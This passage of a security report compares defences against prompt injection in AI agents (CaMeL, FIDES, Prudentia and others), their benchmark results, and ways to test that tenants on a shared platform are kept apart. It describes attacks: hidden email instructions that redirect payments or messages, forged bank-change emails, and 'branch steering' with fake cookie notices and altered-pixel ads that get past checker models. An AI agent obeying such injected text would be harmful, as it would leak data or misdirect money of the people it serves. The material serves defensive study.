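3. The quarantined model extracts the address. The interpreter accepts only text in the form of an email address, and tags it as derived from an outsider's email.
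4. Before `send_email` runs, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. This one allows an email without further approval only if the recipient's address is trusted.

The thief's address came from the email and isn't among the recruiter's known contacts, so the interpreter stops and prompts the recruiter. The wording of the hidden line doesn't affect this check, because it uses the tags and doesn't rely on a model to detect the attack.

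The same check would stop the genuine contact if she had just changed her address. The interpreter can't tell her new address from a thief's, so it asks the recruiter the same question in both cases, and the recruiter has to answer correctly. Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies. The CaMeL paper lists both burdens among the reasons prompt injection is not fully solved, and Willison admits he finds such policies hard to think through even after two decades in application security.

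CaMeL also checks each call only when it is about to run, so a long program may do most of its work before the interpreter refuses the last step. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole program beforehand. It works out every order in which the program's steps could run and looks for one that breaks a rule, such as a payment before an approval. If it finds one, the privileged model gets an explanation and can rewrite the program before any tools run.

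This early check could enforce 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies examined. Others depend on facts that can change while the program runs, such as who can open a shared file, so CaMeL's own checks are still necessary. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects that Python makes such analysis difficult, because a value's type can change and errors can change which code runs next. CaMeLoT avoids some of this difficulty by relying on CaMeL's restricted version of Python.

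### A false email without an instruction

CaMeL protects tool calls, but a thief may not need one. Suppose the finance director asks the assistant what the timber merchant's latest email says about invoice 318, and a thief wrote that email in the merchant's name. The email falsely says that the merchant has changed banks and gives a new account number, but it contains no hidden instruction.

The program fetches the email, gets a summary from the quarantined model and shows it to the director. Every check passes, because showing text to the person who asked for it changes nothing and reveals nothing to outsiders. The director believes the summary and types a new request to pay the invoice into the new account.

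CaMeL trusts values that come from the user, so it now trusts the account number the director typed, although it had tagged the same number as untrusted a minute earlier. A rule that accepts the account number only from the supplier's record would still block the payment, but CaMeL's tags alone would not. Willison described a similar weakness in 2023, in which an attacker persuades the user to copy text into or out of the assistant.

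The assistant could reduce this risk by showing where each part of a summary came from, so that the director sees an unfamiliar sender beside the new account number, but it can't ensure that the summary is true. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler example, in which an email causes the quarantined model to return an empty summary. Requiring trusted data for every part of a message would prevent that, but then the assistant couldn't send anyone a summary of outside email.

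### One label for trust, another for secrecy

At Microsoft, Costa and colleagues built FIDES, a system that uses *information-flow control*. Every piece of data carries an *integrity* label, which records whether the data is trusted, and a *confidentiality* label, which records who may read it. Software works out the labels of anything made from that data.

Suppose the finance director asks for a note that combines the staff budget with an email from the timber merchant:

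```
staff budget       trusted      readers: {director, manager, recruiter}
merchant's email   untrusted    readers: {director, manager, merchant}
----------------------------------------------------------------------
combined note      untrusted    readers: {director, manager}
```

The note is untrusted because one of its sources is untrusted. Only people allowed to read both sources may read the note. The same rule protects the salary list in a shared channel. Each label can only become more restrictive as the assistant combines more data.

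FIDES uses the labels in two rules. The first requires the assistant to choose any action with consequences, such as a payment, using trusted data alone. The second allows data to go to any of its permitted readers. A tool that sends data can run if either rule is satisfied, so the director can deliberately share a file with an outsider. An assistant misled by the merchant's email might still send the combined note to the workshop manager, but it couldn't send the note to the merchant.

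CaMeL writes its whole program in advance, whereas the main model in FIDES chooses one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores the data under a name and shows the model only the name. The model can ask a quarantined model to work on the data, or it can read the data itself. If it reads an untrusted email, the whole conversation becomes untrusted, and the assistant can no longer take actions that require trust.

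FIDES can also limit how much information from untrusted text reaches the main model. For example, the main model can have the quarantined model answer only yes or no when asked whether an email requests a meeting. An attacker can still make that answer false, but one word is very unlikely to carry an instruction. A company could therefore decide to let the assistant create a calendar entry based on that answer.

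The labels don't cover everything an outsider could learn. If the assistant books a meeting only when a confidential file mentions redundancies, anyone who can see the calendar learns something about the file, even though none of its text was copied there. Costa and colleagues chose not to block such leaks, because they would have had to forbid the assistant to use any publicly visible tool after reading a secret.

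### Dividing by application

IsolateGPT, a research system from 2025, runs each connected application in an isolated environment with its own model and memory. A malicious calendar connector therefore can't read the CVs that the mail application has handled. A central hub carries requests between applications with the user's permission.

This separation helps less when one application both reads untrusted text and takes actions. The recruiter's mail application reads messages from strangers and sends replies, so an attacker can misuse it through a hidden instruction without crossing into another application. CaMeL's two models would divide those jobs even within the mail application.

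*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) presents SEAgent, which uses *mandatory access control*, meaning a central authority sets rules that individual users and programs can't relax. SEAgent keeps a map of the agent system and a memory of security information. When an agent calls a tool, SEAgent compares the map with a database of patterns written as policies. If one matches, SEAgent can block the call or display a warning.

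Central rules suit leaks that involve several agents, such as the one from the salary list through a shared folder to the customer newsletter. An administrator could forbid any path from the list to the newsletter, whichever agents it passes through. But someone has to anticipate that path and write a rule against it. IsolateGPT's barriers don't require a list of harmful paths, although users must approve some harmless cooperation between applications.

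Teams of agents raise the same problem for CaMeL, since one agent's output becomes another's input. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to such teams and tests it with five models.

### What the tests found

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, the 2024 benchmark that Shi and colleagues also used to test Progent. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks, set in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack accounts. Code checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

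| Design and source | Model | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without a defence (Costa and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 152 | 70% to 99%, depending on the type of account |
| FIDES (Costa and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 0 | 41% to 59%, depending on the type of account |
| CaMeL (*AutoDojo*) | Five smaller models | 0% to 1.8% | 26% to 53%, depending on the model |
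| CaMeL (Nikolaou and colleagues) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not tested | 51% |

The checks account for FIDES's perfect score. When Costa and colleagues switched them off but kept the rest of the system, 21 attacks succeeded. They also corrected some results by hand, because AgentDojo's code had counted a few attacks as successful even though the checks had blocked the harmful call.

The labels in that test were unusually good because Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. FIDES therefore started with labels that covered every place an attack could appear. A real company has to decide for itself whether a calendar entry or a colleague's shared file may contain an outsider's text, and a wrong "trusted" label would let an attack through.

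*AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL with newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and with stronger attacks than AgentDojo's fixed texts. The stronger attacks did hardly any better. On Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, they succeeded 0.5% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the fixed texts. Rewording an attack can get it past a filter, but CaMeL checks where data such as an address came from, which rewording doesn't change.

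Dividing the assistant this way leaves some tasks unfinished. In tests by Nikolaou and colleagues, CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 tasks when there were no attacks. In 22 tasks, the program was allowed to run but didn't do what the user wanted, with or without the researchers' early check. In 17 more, both CaMeL and the early check blocked the program. A better planning model should reduce the 22 failures, but it may not help with the 17 unless it also finds an approach that the policies allow.

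FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, up from 41% with GPT-4o. Costa and colleagues attribute the improvement to o1's better understanding of how to work with hidden data.

By 2026, AgentDojo had become too easy a test to distinguish between defences. *APPA* (2026) did not use it because leading models resisted all its standard attacks without any defence. However, *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a test with 272,000 attacks in which injected instructions succeeded against all 13 leading models, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

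*APPA* also describes a newer label-based system that, after blocking a call, helps the agent find another way to finish its task. On a different benchmark, AgentThreatBench, none of 720 attacks succeeded with three models, and the agents completed 64% to 77% of their tasks. Loosening the restrictions raised task completion to between 90% and 92.5%, but 30% to 39.5% of the attacks then succeeded.

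### When the instructions are in the email

A fixed plan works for the shortlist, because the recruiter's request determines every step, but not for "Carry out the tasks in Alice's email", because the privileged model can't plan tasks it isn't allowed to read. Costa and colleagues found that about 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks depend in this way on what the agent reads, compared with only 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks. The flexibility a company loses therefore depends heavily on the work it gives the assistant.

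FIDES can open Alice's email, but a person must then approve every payment or booking in it. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, reply that many agents without FIDES's labels also ask for approval. In one widely used editor, for example, the programming assistant GitHub Copilot can read files without approval but asks before other tool calls. Kolluri and colleagues argue that a fair comparison should count approvals as well as completed tasks.

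Prudentia extends FIDES with a main model that is given the labels and the rules. Before opening untrusted data, the model must give a reason and list the expected tool calls. It can also prompt the user to *endorse* a text, which means accepting the text as trusted. If Alice's email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls.

With GPT-5 on AgentDojo, the results were:

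| Design | Tasks completed without asking anyone | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Total approvals on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that asks before every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52 |
| The same agent, asking only when the labels require it | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7 |

By this measure, the labels let the agent finish more work without asking for approval. Users are also more likely to read each request when they see seven instead of 52. However, Kolluri and colleagues counted these requests in tests without attacks, and assumed that a person would recognise and reject a harmful call.

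Endorsement makes that assumption more important. If Alice's email quotes a stranger's message containing a hidden instruction, a user who endorses the email also makes that instruction trusted. The assistant could then carry it out without asking. Ten separate requests would have given the user a chance to notice the odd one. A safer request for endorsement would show the full text, including anything hidden, and name everyone who wrote part of it.

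The extra planning also costs money. Kolluri and colleagues estimated that an average task with GPT-4o cost 0.4 to 1.1 US cents for an ordinary agent with label checks, 1.5 to 3.3 cents for FIDES and 3.9 to 6.3 cents for Prudentia. Prudentia also took more steps, and therefore more time. They hadn't tried to make it cheaper. A few extra cents matter little if they save a person from checking a payment, but they would add up on a platform that runs millions of small tasks.

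In May, Microsoft (2026) added FIDES as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its kit for building agents. Developers can now use labels without building the system themselves, but they still have to decide which data to trust and which tools to protect.

### Labels that spread too far

A label can spread to data it has nothing to do with. If the recruiter's assistant reads one stranger's CV in the morning, everything it writes later in the same conversation is labelled untrusted. By the afternoon, it may need approval to book a meeting the recruiter requested directly. Secrecy labels spread too, and after reading several confidential files, the assistant may not be allowed to send its answer to anyone.

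These restrictions follow from the cautious assumption that every input to a model may have influenced every part of its output. Replacing untrusted data with a name avoids many of the restrictions, because the main model receives only the name. Starting a new conversation for each task also helps, but the assistant then loses information from the previous conversation.

A more ambitious solution is to estimate which inputs influenced an output and keep only their labels. *Sightline* (2026) calls the unnecessary labels *label creep* and tests such an estimate on AgentDojo. The estimate removed significantly more unnecessary labels than six of seven alternative methods. It kept the labels on almost all the data that had led to harmful calls, and no attack got past the trust rule. The tests used small models, mainly Qwen3-8B.

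"Almost all" is a weaker guarantee than the cautious rule provides. Under that rule, an attacker's text always keeps its untrusted label, but an estimate can be wrong, and attackers may learn to write text that causes such errors. A platform could use the estimate to require fewer approvals for calendar entries while keeping the cautious rule for payments.

### Agents that use a screen

CaMeL and FIDES rely on tools with clear meanings, such as `send_email`. An agent that operates a computer through its screen has only clicks and keystrokes, which are hard to write rules about. The agent also seems to need to see the screen before each action, and the screen may contain untrusted text.

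*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts both systems by having the privileged model plan for many possible screens in advance. The plan includes alternatives, such as what to do if a website displays a cookie notice. A quarantined model reports what is on the screen and finds the positions to click. The average plan contained 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches on AgentDojo.

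The division worked better than one might expect, but it greatly reduced performance. Of 109 automatically checkable tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the division, the divided version solved 31 on the first attempt and 62 within five attempts. Extra attempts help only if a person or program can recognise the successful one, and a failed attempt may already have changed a file or sent a message.

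The adapted CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undivided agent, and the adapted FIDES used 29.6 times as many. FIDES has to resend the complete history to its main model at every step, while CaMeL plans once. Planning in advance therefore uses far fewer tokens for long tasks on a screen.

An attacker can't add a new action to the plan, but can still misuse one it contains by influencing which branch the plan follows. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already included a step for finding and clicking cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and opened the attacker's website.

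Foerster and colleagues tried two defences. Comparing the screen with the page's underlying code worked for simple advertisements, whose code identified them as advertising, but failed for a more complex kind. A second model that checked the first couldn't reliably tell fake notices from real ones without also rejecting many harmless clicks. An advertisement with specially altered pixels got past both defences. They had left out CaMeL's policies because a click has no fixed meaning that a rule could cover.

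Labels can work in a browser if software can separate the website's own buttons from text written by its users. Kolluri and colleagues tested Prudentia on simulated versions of GitLab and the discussion site Reddit, hiding all posts and issue descriptions from the main model. Attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the site and the model. None diverted Prudentia, which also needed no approvals. But the tasks only involved posting a comment or voting for a post, so the agent never had to read the hidden text to decide what to do.

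Another approach is to check what a click does. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, which applies its rules to the requests that a browser sends to a website. Whichever button the agent clicks, the browser has to send a request to post a comment or make a payment, and a rule can allow or block it. The rules need information from the website's developers about what each request means. Foerster and colleagues consider this approach a natural fit for browsers but hard to extend to desktop programs, where a click may change a file without sending any message that software could check.

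## How can a platform show that its tenants are kept apart, and who must do what?

The law firm can read the example platform's promises about separation, but it can't inspect the code or machines behind them. The operator can offer better evidence by setting up two tenants of its own, attacking each from the other, and checking whether any data crossed between them.

### A test with two tenants

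The test needs two tenants, A and B, and a trial account, T. The operator should put all three on the same servers, because tenants on separate machines could pass a test that neighbours would fail. It then goes as follows:

1. The tester plants a *marker* in every place where the platform keeps A's data, such as a record, an uploaded file, an agent's instructions and the assistant's memory. A marker is a made-up item that exists nowhere else. Each place gets a different one, so a marker that turns up in the wrong account also identifies its source.
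2. Signed in as A's user, the tester carries out every operation the platform offers, saves the requests and confirms that they work.
3. The tester sends the same requests with B's and T's credentials, leaving A's identifiers in place.
4. The tester repeats these steps with B as the victim, and then T.
5. The tester searches everything each account can see, and then the operator's internal systems, for the other accounts' markers.

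Three accounts make six pairs of attacker and victim, so a platform with 150 kinds of request needs 900 replays. Software can run that many after every update.

The second step guards against a false pass. If a request was badly formed, its replay from B's account would fail for that reason, and the platform would seem to have blocked it.

A request can also succeed when the response is empty. One of Dify's endpoints carried out a stranger's request without returning anything, so the tester has to check whether A's data has changed. Some changes leak data only later, as changes to Dify's trace settings did. A's user should send a few new messages after the replays, and the tester should look for them in B's and T's accounts.

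A good marker contains a random code and an odd fact that would survive rewording, such as an order for 4,817 walnut pegs from a customer who doesn't exist. Twelve letters and digits allow about 5 × 10¹⁸ codes, so a model won't produce the right one by luck. The marker needs the odd fact because a summary might leave out the code.

| Where A's data might turn up | How the tester looks for it | Why a plain text search isn't enough |
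|---|---|---|
| Answers | Ask B's and T's assistants about the odd fact | The model may reword or translate it |
| Search index | Send searches from B that closely match A's record | The index may store passages as numbers |
| Prompt cache | Time a request from B that begins with A's text | The cache holds calculations rather than text |
| Logs and traces | Search what B's administrator can open, then the operator's own logs | Software may encode or split the text |
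| Memory | Start new conversations in B over the following days | The assistant may have saved the fact in other words |

If a marker appears in a log that only the operator's engineers can read, it hasn't crossed between tenants, but the operator has another copy to protect. A customer with two accounts could run the replays itself, with the operator's permission, but only the operator can search the internal logs and caches.

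### What a pass proves

If an endpoint never checks the tenant, one replay is enough to find out. Other faults appear only occasionally, for example when two requests arrive at the same instant and the software mixes them up. If such a fault affects a share p of requests, the chance that n independent requests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible:

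```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05    →    p ≈ 3 / n

n = 3,000 clean requests    →    p could still be 0.1%
```

On a platform that handles a million requests a day, a leak rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 leaks a day. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million requests with no leaks, sent under the same load as real traffic.

The test also covers only the paths that somebody thought to list. A tester who didn't know that ChatGPT's containers shared a package store would not have searched its labels. The tester can cover roles within a tenant by planting markers that only A's administrator may read and replaying requests as A's guest. To test the boundary between user and assistant, the tester has to plant instructions as well as records.

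A system that passes a test can also fail it later, because an update can reopen access, as one did at Lovable. *Cross-Tenant Context Isolation Failure in ChatGPT* (Uzonyi, 2026) recommends regularly sending cross-tenant test queries to the live system, and cites advice from OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes security guidance.

### A leak or an invention?

Uzonyi became interested in testing because ChatGPT gave him what looked like a stranger's health data during what he describes as ordinary use. He reported it through Bugcrowd, a company that handles such reports for OpenAI. A reviewer closed the report as not reproducible and asked for proof of impact. Reviewers treated a follow-up as a duplicate, and Uzonyi filed again. OpenAI then reopened the case because a broader internal review had confirmed a technical problem that "occurred only in narrow conditions". It fixed the problem,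 rated the report critical and paid $2,000.

It is unclear whether the data belonged to a real person. Uzonyi writes that OpenAI confirmed it did, but he also writes in his account of the case that OpenAI "did not confirm" it. The fix and the reward are good evidence of a real fault, but weaker evidence of whose data appeared. Uzonyi suggests the cause may have been a mix-up in a prompt cache or a document search that skipped its user filter, but he had no access to OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI hasn't published the cause.

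A model's output is weak evidence of a leak because a model can write a convincing medical record for a patient who doesn't exist. Uzonyi sensibly recommends checking output against real records when it contains consistent details, such as dates and diagnostic codes. But those details prove less than he suggests in arguing that a model would be unlikely to invent them coherently. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests an older model, o3, answered questions about deleted images 86.7% of the time.

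Even a match with a real customer can be a coincidence. Suppose an answer contains an invented name and date of birth, and 10,000 of the platform's users have that name. If their birth dates are spread evenly over 80 years, or about 29,200 days, there is a 29% chance that at least one was born on that date. A match on a record number or several sentences of text would be much stronger evidence of a leak.

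To resolve such a dispute, the operator has to trace the particular answer. It needs:

- the full text that the model received, including any retrieved passages and their owners
- the cache entries that the model reused, because a mix-up there could leave the logged text looking normal
- a search of other customers' records for the exact details in the answer

If the details reached the model from another customer's file, the platform leaked them. If they appear in none of these places, the model almost certainly invented them. The hardest result to interpret is a close match with a real record when nothing shows how that record reached the model. The model may have memorised the text during training, or the logs may be incomplete.

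The person who saw the data can help by saving the conversation and the exact time, and reporting it before the operator deletes its logs. Asking the model where it got the data doesn't help, because it may invent that answer too. Repeating the prompt proves little when the fault is rare. Uzonyi therefore wants these reports to go to a reviewer with access to internal logs before anyone can close them as not reproducible. That would have helped in his case, but the operator would still be judging itself. If the user and the operator still disagree, an outside investigator needs access to the same logs.

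### Dividing the work

Suppose the furniture maker buys a personnel agent from a small software company, which runs it on a large cloud platform. Three organisations can now each assume that another one is checking permissions. In a companion to the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) divide the work among them:

| | Agent's developer | Deploying organisation | Cloud platform |
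|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Check access before each tool call and limit the rate of calls | Keep the agent from getting excessive control of its machine | Provide isolated environments |
| Identity | Build the means to issue credentials and prove who authorised the agent | Renew and cancel credentials | Tie credentials to their environment, so that stolen copies don't work elsewhere |
| Records | Log inputs, tool calls, their values and results | Protect the logs from tampering and set up alerts | Keep records consistent across agents, if it runs the software that coordinates them |

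The checks in the first cell also appear in OWASP's guide to threats against agents, which adds that developers should detect attempts to bypass the limits.

Bengio and colleagues assign one duty, isolating the agent, to whoever controls the product that people use. If the software company sells a finished service, it has to isolate the agent. If the furniture maker installs the agent itself, the duty passes to the furniture maker and its cloud platform. On the example platform, the operator wrote the assistant and also runs the machines, so it has the duties in both the first and the last column.

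In its July guidance, Microsoft recommends that the deploying organisation give each agent its own identity, a written purpose and a named owner who answers for it. Enterprise Security Tech reports on similar government guidance, which warns that a compromised agent could approve payments while its actions look legitimate in the logs.

Good logs make such an incident easier to investigate. Microsoft wants each entry to include the identities of the agent and its user, the agent's role and permissions at that moment, and an identifier that links entries across systems. A log that contains only the model's replies is "useless for forensics".

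Microsoft also advises companies to rehearse shutting an agent down. The furniture maker would practice disabling the agent's identity, confirming that its tokens no longer work, and reversing a batch of unwanted changes. Each connected service must check permissions on every call.

If the recruiter sets up a nightly job and then leaves the furniture maker, the agent may keep working under the recruiter's authority. Bengio and colleagues ask organisations to decide in advance whether the credentials behind such jobs expire, pass to somebody else or need fresh approval.

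### Which of this is law?

Most of this division of responsibility is advisory. Bengio and colleagues find support for least privilege in guidance from Singapore, the United States and China, but write that it is "not yet an enforceable regulation".

The EU's AI Act goes further on records. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Software that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk, so the recruiter's assistant would probably need such logs, while an assistant that pays invoices might not. These duties don't apply yet because an amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

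Data protection laws already apply when data leaks. Uzonyi, who isn't a lawyer, notes that a company that exposes health data may have to notify the authorities or the people affected, depending on the country.

In the United States, companies often look to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency whose guidance is mostly voluntary. Its work on agents is at an early stage. In February, NIST published a draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), asking companies how they identify agents and what makes agents different from other software. It proposed a demonstration project but set no rules. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a talk on 10 November, reports that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses and describes the project as still planned. NIST now publishes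 material and takes comments on a rolling basis. In October it added a blog post on design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

If the project goes ahead, it would produce a practical guide built with commercial products, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* notes that the project would not initially cover outside agents from untrusted sources. This is a serious gap for a platform where a stranger's agent can open a trial account.

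NIST has finished guidelines on a closely related subject, protecting access tokens, and announced them on 15 September (NIST, 2026). They recommend how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and cancel tokens, according to Jadhav (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*. Agents use the same kinds of token, so operators can apply this advice now. Agent identity itself still had no ratified standard in mid-2026, according to Forkast's *What is agent identity*, so if a vendor advertises compliance with one, a customer should ask which document it means.

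### Who bears the burden of a broad default?

Vendors have a reasonable case for easy setup, because customers want to know whether an agent is useful before they spend weeks on its permissions. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August blog post, acknowledges that companies are under pressure to get a return on their AI spending and that a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get an agent running. It also warns that for consumers the "secure path" has to be the "easy path". If safe delegation is too difficult, people will give the agent their own password, and the connected service may be unable to tell the agent from its user.

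Microsoft warns that customers choose broad access themselves to get a pilot working. A narrow default would slow them down but wouldn't stop them from doing this.

Customers can argue that the operator should do this work because they can't see enough of the platform to do it themselves. A Vertex AI customer had to know about the broad default account before replacing it, and no customer of a shared platform can check how the operator separates its internal services. Leaving the work to customers is also inefficient. If 10,000 tenants each need two hours to find and narrow a setting, they spend 20,000 hours on a change that the operator could make once. If 5% never make the change, 500 tenants remain exposed.

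The vendors' argument is strongest for permissions within one tenant. Only the furniture maker knows whether its support agent needs the staff handbook, and an operator that guesses too narrowly will break useful agents. Even there, the operator could offer ready-made roles for common jobs, or broad trial access that expires after two weeks and works only on sample data. The argument fails for any default that exposes one tenant to another. Customers gain nothing from such access and usually have no way to find it, so the operator alone should be responsible for preventing it.

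Advice alone may not make a platform do this. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and call for stronger incentives and accountability. A large customer can create some of these incentives by contract. The law firm might ask for the result, date and software version of each two-tenant test, notice of changed defaults, and access to relevant logs after an incident. A trial user or a ten-person company can't negotiate such terms and has to rely on the defaults.

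### A copy for one customer

The law firm could instead avoid sharing the software. In a *single-tenant deployment*, one customer gets its own copy of the application and database, and sometimes its own machines. Either the operator or the customer can run it.

| Arrangement | What it removes | What it leaves to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service | The work of running and updating the platform | Roles, connectors and agents, and trust in the operator's separation of tenants |
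| Single-tenant, run by the operator | Other customers in the same application and database | Roles, connectors and agents, and trust in the operator's staff and any services that remain shared |
| Single-tenant, run by the customer | The operator's routine access to stored data as well | All of the platform's security, including updates, backups and monitoring |

With its own copy of the application, the law firm no longer depends on a tenant check in every endpoint. A trial user can't retrieve the firm's documents by entering another identifier, because they are in a different database from the trial user's. But separate copies may still share something important, as when one secret worked for every ServiceNow customer's installation. The firm's copy may also send prompts to an outside model provider that serves many companies, so the firm has to ask about every service behind the application.

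If the firm runs the platform itself, it has more control but much more work. It would have to notice each security flaw, work out which version contains the fix, and install it, which was difficult even for attentive Dify users. It would also have to isolate its agents. Bengio and colleagues cite a warning from Huawei Cloud that without isolation, OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, runs directly on the machine with its user's permissions, so an attacker who takes over the agent gains full control of the machine. They also cite work by Anthropic on why an agent needs limits on both file and network access, since an attacker can use whichever is left open to get around the limit on the other.

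Google has proposed a partial alternative, in which agents run inside protected hardware that keeps data encrypted even during processing. This could make sharing a machine safer, but it wouldn't help if the application failed to check the tenant, because it would decrypt the document and send it to the wrong customer.

None of these arrangements protects the law firm from its own guests or from an instruction hidden in an email, because the assistant has the same access to the firm's files wherever it runs. For a firm whose documents would be very damaging in a competitor's hands, a separate copy run by the operator is probably worth the extra cost. A small furniture maker with nobody to install updates is probably safer on a shared service that regularly passes a two-tenant test.
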